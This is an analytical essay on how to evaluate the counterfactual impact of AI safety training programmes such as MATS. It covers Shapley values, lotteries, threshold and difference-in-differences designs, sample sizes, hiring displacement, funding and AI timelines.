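A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Shapley values can credit people for work that somebody else has already covered. Suppose one bootcamp brings ten people into the field every year, and a second would recruit the same ten. The second bootcamp's Shapley value is five people, although opening it would add nobody. The commenter seems right to conclude that Shapley values are a way to assign credit and not a guide to what to do.

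Using them to assign credit also has problems. The result depends on who is on the list. If MATS and the grant were both necessary, MATS gets half. If the list also includes Hobbhahn himself, his MATS mentor and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital, and all five were necessary, MATS gets a fifth. MATS and the mentor together get two fifths, so a programme can increase its share by counting its staff separately. Another commenter disliked that necessary contributors share credit equally, however much effort each put in. A Long-Term Future Fund grant that took a few hours to approve would get as much credit as months of mentoring.

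Perhaps the biggest obstacle to using Shapley values is the information they require. To estimate the counterfactual impact of MATS, an evaluator has to imagine one world that didn't happen, whereas a Shapley value requires an outcome for every combination of contributors. Catherine Brewer passed through at least four organisations on her way to a job, which makes at least 16 combinations, only one of which happened. In practice, people will assume that every contributor was necessary and divide the credit equally, which is simple but gives a poor estimate.

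### Which number to use

The choice between the two measures depends on what a funder is deciding.

| Decision | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Whether to renew one programme while the others carry on | Its counterfactual impact, given the others |
| Whether to keep or cut two programmes together | The effect of the pair, compared with the cost of both |
| How two funders should split a cost that neither would pay alone | The Shapley values, or any other split they both accept |
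| How much several programmes have achieved in total | Shares of credit that add up to 100% |

Suppose, using invented figures, that Apollo is worth $1 million to two funders and needed both MATS and the grant, and that each funder would pay $600,000 for one of them. If both funders look at counterfactual impact, each sees a benefit of $1 million for $600,000 and pays, so together they spend $1.2 million on something worth $1 million. If they use Shapley values, each sees a benefit of only $500,000 and rightly refuses.

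But if Hobbhahn has already received and spent the grant by the time he applies to MATS, the other funder should pay. Spending the remaining $600,000 would produce the full $1 million of value, but a Shapley value of $500,000 would wrongly discourage them from doing so. People usually go through programmes one after another, so funders of later stages are often in this position.

Surveys rarely collect enough information to work out any number except the first. To divide the credit for Apollo between MATS and the grant, someone would have to ask Hobbhahn what he would have done with only the grant, with only MATS, and with neither. A programme could ask its ten most successful alumni these three questions in an afternoon.

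## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

Following similar people who didn't take part is a better way to estimate the counterfactual than asking participants in a survey to imagine their lives without the programme. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit had published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes, used AI to find published results and then checked each figure against its source.

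| What programmes had published or done | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcomes chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures came with the least explanation. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure, 70% (58 of 83 alumni), in an appeal for donations.

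No programme seems to have published a comparison since the audit, though ML4Good hopes to. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. If so, funders could get more evidence by asking programmes for it.

### What selection does to a comparison

Comparing participants with non-participants can be misleading, as research on American colleges shows. Graduates of elite colleges earn more, but those colleges admit people who would probably have earned more anyway. To separate the effect of the college from the advantages students already had, Ge, Isaac and Miller (2018), in *Elite Schools and Opting In*, compared people who applied to similar colleges and received similar acceptances and rejections, but attended colleges of different selectivity. Where people apply reflects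 their ambition, and colleges' decisions reflect qualities that are missing from the researchers' data.

The earnings advantage disappeared among men, but among women, attending a college with a 100-point higher average score on the SAT admissions test still raised earnings by 14%. Selection can therefore explain all of an apparent benefit for one group but not for another, and the comparison was needed to find out which.

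The equivalent for MATS would be to compare fellows with people who turned down an offer. This would probably work less well than it does for colleges. About 30% of the students in the matched sample chose a less selective college than the best one that admitted them, but few people are likely to turn down MATS, and those who do may already have a job in the field. Far more applicants are rejected than turn down an offer.

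### A lottery among qualified applicants

In a lottery, organisers decide which applicants are good enough, draw names for the places at random, and follow everyone in the draw, including winners who drop out. Let Y be 1 for someone who works in AI safety 18 months later and 0 for someone who doesn't. Then

effect of an offer = average Y of winners − average Y of losers

A programme can use a lottery to decide which applicants are offered a place. If 60 of 100 winners and 40 of 100 losers later work in AI safety, the offer raised the share by 20 percentage points. Since chance decided who won, any differences between the groups in talent, ambition or other unmeasured traits should be due to luck.

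Some winners will turn down their place, and some losers will get in later. To estimate the effect of taking part, the evaluator divides by the difference in participation:

effect of taking part = effect of an offer ÷ (share of winners who took part − share of losers who took part)

If 90 winners and 10 losers took part, the effect is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 points. The division assumes that an offer has no effect on people who would take part either way or not at all. The result is the average effect on people in the draw who took part because they won, so it doesn't cover outstanding applicants whom the organisers admitted without a draw.

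Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity in a neighbouring field, has run two such lotteries, which it describes in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. It randomly selected 68 of 134 applicants for a one-hour advice call and 161 of 321 applicants for a nine-week online course. It turned the others away and surveyed everyone six months after they had applied. It had published its analysis plans in advance.

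Animal Advocacy Careers found tentative signs that both services helped people's careers, though neither changed their attitudes. But the people it had turned away were less likely to complete the second survey, so the groups that answered were no longer random. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of about the same size, none statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. This is a better measure because it doesn't require anyone to reply, but a year is a short time to change careers.

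Only 42 of the 161 people invited to the course finished it. Leaving out the other 119 would have biased the comparison, because people who finish a course are more determined than people who don't, and there was no way to remove the less determined people from the control group too.

Animal Advocacy Careers found its participant numbers slightly disappointing and decided that, if it repeated the service, it would not turn away half of the applicants again. Turning applicants away is a real drawback when a service has room for everyone. A programme that already rejects most applicants could select participants by lottery and still fill the same number of places.

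### Applicants just above and below the threshold

Organisers who don't want to draw lots can use their existing near-miss applicants. Suppose everyone who scores at least c gets a place. The evaluator keeps the applicants who scored close to c, plots their later outcomes against their scores, fits one line to the people below the threshold and another to those above, and measures the gap between the lines at c. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The equation is

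Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + gD(S − c) + error

where S is the applicant's score and D is 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for those below. The slope is b below the threshold and b + g above it. The gap, τ, is the estimated effect of admission on people at the threshold.

The design requires that, without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score. This assumption fails if organisers moved their favourites above the threshold, or if another benefit, such as a travel grant, began at the same score. The threshold doesn't have to be arbitrary. ML4Good's absolute bar would work, since an organiser there expected the 15th and 16th best applicants to differ very little.

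The clearest example comes from the Netherlands, where the national research council awards early-career grants of €250,000 strictly in order of evaluation score. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
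| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in other grants. Yet publications and citations showed no jump at the threshold. The grant helped people's careers without any measurable improvement in their research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern for British medical researchers overall, although women who won grants did improve their citations. If an AI safety fellowship worked like this, a study that counted only jobs would report a success even though the research was no better. (It would also miss displacement, as would the other designs here.)

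The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Researchers later repeated the analysis with data from six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, early grant winners were 11 percentage points more likely than other applicants to win a later grant, but the difference was only about 3 points among applicants near the threshold, so most of the overall gap came from selection.

The difference between the 40% and 59% in the table may mean that rejection discouraged people. If the narrow winners had applied more often than the losers but succeeded at the same rate, their chance of a mid-career grant would have been about 15%, compared with 10% for the losers. So perhaps a third of the 16-point gap came from losers giving up. Similarly, if rejection by MATS makes someone leave the field, comparing participants with rejected applicants counts that loss as a benefit of MATS, even if a lottery decided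 who was rejected. The estimate is still correct for someone deciding whether to admit one more applicant, but it is too high for a funder deciding whether the programme should exist, because without MATS nobody would have been rejected.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) used thresholds to study Start-Up Chile, a government-backed accelerator for new companies. They found no sign that cash and office space alone improved a company's performance, but companies that also received business training did better. MATS could similarly isolate the effect of its funded extension by comparing fellows who narrowly received it with those who narrowly didn't.

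#### When the threshold isn't strict

In many programmes, an applicant's score influences admission but does not decide it. An evaluator can still divide the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in participation, just as with a lottery. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) used this method for all 35 public universities in Texas. Scoring just above a university's test-score threshold raised an applicant's chance of enrolling there by 15 percentage points. Those who enrolled as a result became 12 percentage points more likely to earn a degree, so the jump in degrees at the threshold must have been only about 1.8 points (15% of 12). A study needs a lot of data to detect a jump that small.

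Mountjoy also shows how much the usual alumni figures can exaggerate a university's effect. Narrowly admitted students attended universities whose students later earned $6,700 more on average than those at the places they would otherwise have attended, but their own earnings rose by only $3,300.

The score threshold for reaching MATS's final stage is the wrong one to use for this comparison. Applicants who only just passed it in summer 2026 had practically no chance of a place, so estimating the effect of taking part would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Some applicants also reached the final stage with scores below the threshold. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked about 11% of one such group.

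The mentors' own rankings would work better. An evaluator could compare the last people each stream accepted with the first people on its waiting list. This comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one, because a mentor with two places may see a big difference between the second and third candidates, but MATS already has the names needed to make it.

### Before and after, with an untreated group

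Sometimes there are no scores or rejected applicants to use. An evaluator can still measure participants and another group before the programme, measure both again later, and compare the changes:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (others after − others before)

This is a difference-in-differences design. The groups can start at different levels, but if they would have changed by the same amount without the programme, the result is the average effect on the people who took part. In the invented BlueDot example, if a comparison group's share in the field had risen from 5% to 24%, the estimated effect would have been 12 percentage points instead of 31.

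The assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the programme is hard to defend for career programmes, because people apply when they are already about to change direction. If nobody in either group works on AI safety at the start, the starting measurements are all zero and the estimate is just the difference between the two groups afterwards, with the usual selection effects. A better estimate requires a measure that already varies between people before the programme, such as how many safety jobs each person has applied for.

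Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, used this design for an effective altruism conference in Australia. They surveyed attendees and a comparison group of non-attendees from the organisers' mailing list and local groups, then surveyed both again six months later. About 42% of the people who answered the first survey dropped out, and the final sample was 78 people.

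The groups were very different from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and knew 12.9 people in the community well enough to ask a favour, compared with 4.9. They also donated less, perhaps because many were students. Six months later, neither group had changed much on any of the 20 numerical measures except donations, which had fallen by A$1,263 among the non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't credit the conference with keeping attendees' donations up. A few large donors who give once a year could explain most of the difference, because the second survey covered the half of the year when they don't give.

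The survey is good evidence against large, widespread changes in what attendees think and do, but it could easily have missed small ones. A commenter on the survey calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one that seemed to appear in its data, and suggested surveying about 200 people in each group. The survey could also have missed very large effects on a few attendees. If one in ten had made a major career change, the sample of 38 attendees would have included only about four of them.

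### How many people a study needs

The necessary sample depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose a share p₀ of the comparison group ends up in AI safety, and a share p₁ of participants does. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a lottery needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people in each group. For a rise from 40 to 60%, that is 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

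A threshold study needs more people because it estimates outcomes at the end of each fitted line, where the line is least certain. If scores are evenly spread, the variance of the estimate is about four times that of a simple average, so the sample has to be about four times as large.

| Rise in the share working in AI safety | Lottery, people in each group | Threshold study, people on each side |
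|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70% | 39 | 160 |
| 40 to 60% | 94 | 380 |
| 40 to 50% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 40 to 45% | 1,530 | 6,100 |

An effect of 20 percentage points may be optimistic. Arb's conservative estimate of the conversion rate for AI Safety Camp was about 8%, and detecting a rise from 40% to 48% would take about 600 people in each group of a lottery. Even more people are needed if some winners don't take part and some losers do. If 90% of winners and 10% of losers take part, an effect of 20 points shrinks to 16, and the number needed in each group rises from 94 to about 150.

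By these numbers, most single-cohort studies are too small. Comparing the 63 people on the MATS waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, without fitting any lines, would reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. Comparing an ARENA cohort of 27 with an equal number of near-miss applicants would reliably detect only differences of about 37 points or more.

A small study can still be informative if evaluators report the range of plausible effects, not just whether the result is significant. Suppose the ARENA comparison found a difference of ten points. The 95% range would run from about −16 to +36, which is far too wide to show whether the bootcamp works. But it would make a claim that ARENA places half of its participants in the field hard to believe. A funder may read "no significant effect" as "no effect" and cut a good programme.

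### Making a shared study work

Thomas-Walters proposes pooling data from many programmes, which would solve much of the sample-size problem. Each programme has its own scoring system, so the evaluator would measure every applicant's distance from their own programme's threshold, as Mountjoy did with hundreds of thresholds in Texas. Comparing people only with others who applied to the same programme in the same round would prevent differences between programmes from distorting the result. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, so finding 380 people near the thresholds on each side looks feasible within a year or two.

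Pooling programmes only gives an estimate of their average effect. A good fellowship and a useless one could together look mediocre, and the organisers of each couldn't tell from the pooled result which one they ran. It would make sense to pool similar programmes, such as full-time research fellowships, and keep online courses separate.

Scores also have to mean roughly the same thing within a round. A technical recruitment manager warned that interviewers can use the same label for quite different qualities, and had seen a hiring round fail for this reason. Programmes could easily test for this by comparing two reviewers' scores for the same application.

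#### Choosing and recording outcomes

Evaluators should publish their outcome measures and analysis plan before seeing any data. If a programme has no effect and they test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publication as a secondary one. Agreeing beforehand on which employers count as AI safety employers would prevent many disputes.

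The people who classify careers shouldn't know which applicants got in. If they know that a "research engineer" went through MATS, they may assume that the job involves safety, but not assume this for a rejected applicant with the same title. Fellows often list the programme on LinkedIn, so hiding the admission decisions in a spreadsheet isn't enough. Someone else would also have to delete the programme from each profile before the classifiers see it.

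#### Consent

Applicants gave programmes their data to get a place, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters says programmes should therefore either get fresh consent or document a legitimate interest in using the data, and should also replace names with codes and never report on individuals. A consent checkbox on future application forms would make later studies easier.

Asking past applicants for consent could bring back the selection problem, since those who are annoyed about their rejection or have left the field may refuse more often. Paying for replies would help, and one commenter suggested giving rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. Paying 400 of them would cost $20,000, about as much as the stipend for one MATS fellow.

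#### Rejected applicants who join another programme

Many rejected applicants will still get training. Some will reapply, as about a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had done, and others will go to another fellowship. In Texas, half of the students whose enrolment depended on the threshold would otherwise have gone to another four-year university.

The evaluator should keep everyone in their original group and record what other training they got. Near-miss applicants who find a place elsewhere are probably among the most able and persistent, so removing them would skew the comparison. Suppose 60% of admitted applicants and 50% of near-miss applicants end up in AI safety, and a quarter of the near-miss group got into an equally good fellowship elsewhere. The effect of this programme, with the others still running, is 10 percentage points. If the other fellowships work equally well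 and everyone admitted took part, the effect of having a fellowship rather than none is 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 points.

A funder deciding whether to renew one programme needs the figure of 10, while one deciding whether to support fellowships at all needs a figure closer to 13. Mountjoy used applicants' other admission offers to help separate the effect of attending a better university from that of attending any four-year university. Fellowships could collect the same information by asking applicants where else they have applied and later checking the results of those applications.

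### The dispute over testing MATS

Kidd responded at length to the audit and its readers. MATS shares more data than most programmes, and he welcomed suggestions for what else to publish, but he doubted that a randomised trial would be worth its costs.

Kidd's main concern is how little time is left. He thinks artificial general intelligence is probably only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and choosing slightly worse fellows could do serious damage by wasting the best mentors' time. The mentors are unpaid volunteers whom MATS regards as its main clients. They choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with people they don't want.

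These are good reasons not to draw lots among all applicants, but weaker ones when a mentor likes the candidates equally. If a mentor has one place left and would gladly take either of two people, tossing a coin has almost no downside and provides a little experimental data, which would accumulate over repeated rounds. Some readers thought it would still feel unfair to lose a place to chance at a critical point in a career. Another replied that scores near the top are mostly noise, and that organisers could explain the draw in advance and give those who lost a certificate saying they had qualified.

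Kidd's argument does not apply to a study of past applicants. Thomas-Walters pointed out that such a study would involve no randomisation, unwanted fellows or weaker cohort, and that urgency is, if anything, a reason to prefer it. It would also address Kidd's worry about slow results. He says the most important outcomes, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. A new experiment would mean waiting that long, but for people who applied in 2024 that time has already passed.

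The Texas data do support one of Kidd's points, that an early result can be badly wrong. At first, narrowly admitted students earned less than narrowly rejected ones, because more of them were still studying. They did not overtake the rejected students until about the sixth year. Similarly, after six months, MATS fellows who take a funded extension might look worse than rejected applicants who went straight into a job.

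Kidd also thinks Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS might be better than an outside evaluation, because the funder employs most of the top AI safety grantmakers and judging research takes technical expertise. He would still prefer an independent evaluation by a capable team, and says he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest.

Judging whether a paper is useful takes expertise, but finding out whether more fellows than applicants who narrowly missed a place have AI safety jobs does not, and expertise can't replace that comparison. One reader argued that a grantmaker's skill lies in choosing between grants, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. The unpublished investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't learn from them or correct them.

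Kidd asked what anyone would do differently with the results of a trial. This is a reasonable question, because a study that can't change a decision is a waste of money. The reader who had proposed the trial thought it wouldn't help much in comparing MATS with other kinds of work, since hardly any of them have been through a trial, but that it could show how MATS helps. For instance, fellows might get more jobs but not better ones. Funders could also use the results. Suppose a study costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of leading a funder to move $20 million to something 20% better. The expected gain is $200,000, twice the cost. These figures are invented, but a study of past applicants doesn't need to be very likely to change a funder's decision to pay for itself.

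The reader also distrusted studies of past data, because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the result. The best protection is for an outside researcher to publish the plan first and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. Programmes in other fast-moving fields have produced rigorous evidence. *Bridging Skills and Employment*, a review of training in digital skills and related programmes, found 26 rigorous evaluations, 15 of them from 2024 or later.

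Kidd's most important point may be that MATS mainly aims to help people enter AI safety work sooner, an effect that a single check of their jobs after a few years could miss entirely. Thomas-Walters replied that this aim makes a threshold study easier, because the evaluator can compare how many months each group took to find a first AI safety job. The reader who proposed the trial suggested following people for three to five years, which would also show whether the rejected applicants caught up.

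### Whether a threshold study misses the people who matter most

If a few participants account for most of a programme's impact, a study of people near the threshold could miss nearly all of it. The ML4Good organiser and someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism both made this objection. The top three people in a camp would never be near the threshold, so the study would not compare them with anyone.

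Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so it may make more difference to people who barely get in. This holds for total impact only if, as applicants get stronger, the programme's effect on their chances shrinks faster than the value of their work grows. Suppose the programme raises a marginal participant's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points. If a top participant's work is worth four times as much, as the organiser's impression of ML4Good camps roughly implies, the programme has more impact through the marginal participant unless it raises the top participant's chance by at least 5 points. If it is worth 59 times as much, as in the more extreme guess that one person produces half of a cohort's impact, that threshold falls to about a third of a point.

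Thomas-Walters could easily be right in the first case, but would be right in the second only if a programme made almost no difference to its best people. Speeding them up even slightly would outweigh the gain to the marginal participant. Apollo Research may be an example, since its founder was already doing safety research before MATS.

The college research offers some support for Thomas-Walters. Ge and colleagues note that studies of less selective colleges tend to find gains in earnings, including for students who barely got in, whereas men at elite colleges seem to have gained nothing. But the elite-college result is an average over the salaries of a few thousand able graduates, which is weak evidence about whether a college helped one of them found an important company.

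If selectors often fail to recognise the best people, some future founders will be near the threshold, and a large enough study would include them. The study would need to measure how valuable people's work is, because recording only whether someone has a job would count a founder the same as a junior engineer. With so few founders, the result would still depend mostly on chance.

A threshold study is therefore the right way to decide whether MATS should admit more people like those on its waiting list. If the study found no effect, MATS would have good reason not to expand but little reason to close. Learning what MATS does for its strongest fellows would require either a lottery that includes strong applicants, which mentors would like least, or research into individual careers and the alternatives each person had.

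## Whether one more trained person adds to the field

Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants can show that a fellowship got someone a job in AI safety, but not that the field gained a person. The employer might otherwise have hired somebody just as good, in which case the alumnus displaced that person and the same work would have been done anyway. A placement adds a whole person to the field only if the alumnus would not have entered it anyway and the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

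### Correcting the average for displacement

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme places 100 alumni in AI safety jobs, 50 of whom would not otherwise have entered the field. If 40% of the jobs those 50 people took would otherwise have stayed empty, the programme has added 20 people to the field. This calculation needs the percentage for those 50 jobs specifically. If the 40% applies to all 100 jobs instead, the programme could have added anywhere from 0 to 40 people, depending on how many of the 40 otherwise empty jobs went to those 50 people.

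The other 30 jobs would have been filled anyway, but perhaps by less capable people. If those people would have done 80% as much good, each of these placements adds the equivalent of a fifth of a person. Together they add six people, which raises the total from 20 to 26.

Let v be the share of jobs that would have stayed empty, and w the value of the replacement's work compared with the alumnus's. The earlier formula for conversions then becomes

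A = probability of conversion × [1 − (1 − v) × w] × years worked × value per year

In the example, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52. It roughly halves the estimated impact per participant. It would also nearly double Arb's figure for the cost per new researcher, which does not account for displacement.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it treats displaced candidates as lost to the field. That would be true of all of them only if the number of jobs were fixed. Some will get another AI safety job, which might otherwise have stayed empty. If half of the displaced candidates do so at every step, and each job has the same 40% chance of otherwise staying empty, the 50 conversions add about 29 people instead of 20, even if every replacement is as good as the alumnus.

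Evaluators are too optimistic if they count every long vacancy as a job that would have stayed empty. If an equally good candidate would have turned up six months later and the alumnus stays for three years, the placement adds only six months of work out of the 36, so v is one sixth.

Alumni who start organisations or live on grants may take money that would have gone to another project, rather than a job that would have gone to another person. Their work should therefore be compared with the project the funder would have supported next.

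### Which jobs are hard to fill

Weronika Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that v and w differ greatly between kinds of job. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That is more than the whole field on McAleese's count, which would reach about 1,400 this autumn after growing by roughly 300 in a year. Even if the field is really twice that size and a tenth of its staff leave each year, there would be only about 850 openings a year. Some graduates will do a second fellowship or already have a job, but the 80% retention that MATS and Clay report for past fellows can't hold for all of this year's fellows unless the field grows much faster.

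Żurek thinks the field is short of other people.

| Role | What Żurek reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers and research managers | Too few to supervise the juniors | Interviews with employers |
| Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Candidates tend to have either experience or commitment to the mission, rarely both | Interviews and unpublished data |
| Fieldbuilders, who recruit, train and connect people | Almost no obvious places to find them outside the community | Recent posts and her own experience |
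| Grantmakers | Only 30 to 60 worldwide | Posts by grantmakers |
| Political operators, and people with both technical and policy skills | In demand | Mostly unpublished data |
| Founders and leaders | Probably scarce | Anecdotes |

Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months, and warns that much of the public information comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving. The evidence is strongest for a shortage of supervisors. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described organisations that had money but nobody to supervise more juniors, so they hired only people who could work almost independently. MATS has less of an interest in finding that employers can't absorb junior researchers than in finding that they value fellowships.

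Newer hiring data also support this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Among the 11 jobs that listed a minimum level of experience, the median minimum was four years.

This is a small sample of public adverts, and a snapshot exaggerates the share of jobs that are slow to fill. If organisations hired equal numbers of seniors and juniors, but senior vacancies stayed open for six months and junior ones for one month, there would be about six senior adverts for every junior one on a typical day. The data are therefore stronger evidence that a junior will struggle to find an advert at any one time than that organisations hire few juniors over a year.

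The correction differs a lot between junior and senior jobs. If 10% of junior jobs would otherwise stay empty and the replacements would be 90% as good, each conversion adds about a fifth of a person. If 60% of senior jobs would stay empty and the replacements would be 60% as good, each conversion adds about three quarters of a person. A senior hire can also create jobs for others. A research manager who makes it possible to employ four more juniors adds up to five people to the field.

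Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why a supposedly neglected field turns away so many people with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants often lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a job needs, and that organisations can't always manage more staff. The lack of skills and knowledge is a reason to train people, but the limit on management is a reason to expect displacement, because one more good applicant doesn't help an employer who can't manage another person.

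Nick answered that technology companies hired and trained people quickly when demand surged during the pandemic, so AI safety organisations should spend money on management and onboarding if those are the bottleneck. That seems right, though they would still need people to do the managing. Another participant in the discussion thought employers make the shortage worse by preferring candidates with a couple of years in the community to those with much more experience elsewhere. If so, some senior jobs are hard to fill partly because of employers' own preferences, and changing how they select candidates would be cheaper than running another fellowship.

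### What employers could tell an evaluator

Employers know much more than alumni about who else could have done a job. The simplest test is to ask a hiring manager, just after an appointment, who else was in the final round and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Suppose that for 30 alumni, managers say that 12 jobs would have stayed empty, nine would have gone to someone equally good and nine to someone 70% as good. The 30 placements then add the equivalent of 14.7 people (12 + 9 × 0.3), before subtracting anything for alumni who would have been in the field anyway.

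Managers may overrate the person they have just chosen, so it would help to compare that person's work test score with the runner-up's. Managers could also look at past hiring rounds in which their first choice declined the job. Whether they then hired the second choice, advertised again or gave up is evidence of what happens when a good candidate is missing, and it doesn't require anyone to guess.

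It would be useful to know, ideally for each type of role, how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply per hire. No single measure is enough, though. A vacancy can stay open for a long time because nobody suitable exists, because the employer is too picky or because the process is slow. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had room for more people but couldn't get the headcount approved. Applicant numbers can also mislead, since Żurek hears that generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

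Nobody appears to have published a study of whether one more trained person adds to the AI safety field. The closest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. This suggests that 80,000 Hours found the candidates, but leaves open whether the next-best candidate for each job would have been nearly as good.

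Even a programme that adds nobody to the field can save employers time on screening, as one reader of Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out. Teichman's interviews support this, since employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone they trust, and a fellowship provides months of observation. If it saves $5,000 of staff time on each of 100 hires, that is worth $500,000 even if all 100 would have got the same jobs anyway. (The figures are invented, but hiring managers could supply real ones.)

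Any estimate of the saving should subtract what the programme spends on selection and the time of the applicants it rejects. The saving also doesn't depend on much training. Some employers told Teichman that they would like four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. If better screening is a large part of what fellowships offer, shorter trials might provide it more cheaply.

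### Who pays the newcomer's salary

Funders can usually pay existing researchers instead of training new ones. In its assessment of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research compared paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year with creating a new one for about $40,000. The $40,000 figure is above Arb's headline range for the camp, so the comparison doesn't especially favour training.

The comparison depends on who pays the newcomer's salary afterwards. If a university, company or government does, the original funder gets all the newcomer's later research for the initial $40,000. If the original funder has to, it pays the $40,000 on top of a normal salary. The table assumes the newcomer works for five years at $80,000 a year.

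| Share of later salary paid by the original funder | Total cost to that funder | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Half | $240,000 | $48,000 |
| All | $440,000 | $88,000 |

Training a new researcher costs the funder less than supporting an existing one of equal quality, unless the funder later pays more than 90% of the new researcher's salary. But displacement is also most likely in the cheapest case. A university post gives the funder good value if it would otherwise have gone to someone working on an unrelated topic, but no value if another safety researcher would have got it. When the funder itself pays for a new post, no other candidate loses a job, although another project may lose the money.

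Arb Research noted that nobody had funding to work on many of the open questions in AI safety, which could mean a shortage of researchers or a shortage of money. Training more researchers does little good if money is short, but it may be the best use of surplus money if funders have more than they can spend on good projects. Holton guessed that new researchers were worth more than extra money for established ones, partly because new researchers can bring in outside funding.

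New donations could mean that one more trained person does add to the field. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects Anthropic's staff and other early shareholders to give a lot more money soon, making good people and projects scarcer than funds. Because training takes time, the reader thinks it should start before the money arrives. When Żurek wrote, a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027, and the company has since filed to do so.

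I find this persuasive as a case for training people who can turn money into jobs, but less so for training more junior researchers. If 45 grantmakers hand out $300 million a year, each is already responsible for nearly $7 million, and Żurek reports that they leave promising grants unmade for lack of time. More money would raise salaries and fund some new organisations, but it wouldn't immediately create supervisors. But grantmaking teams can grow. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. At least some of these roles don't need decades of experience, since Julian Hazell's grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving was his first full-time one in AI safety.

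### How much time is left

Training also helps only if alumni have time to use it. If useful work ends in three years and training takes one, two working years remain. With a ten-year horizon, nine remain, so the same place is worth four and a half times as much. Another six months of training would remove a quarter of the remaining work with the three-year horizon and about 6% with the ten-year one. In Arb's comparison, the funder does better with an existing researcher once it has to pay more than 90% of the newcomer's salary. That threshold falls to 75% if the newcomer has only two working years.

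The horizon now looks much shorter than when most of the evidence on these programmes was collected. The main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

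The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

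Five days after the assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, that a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human team if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

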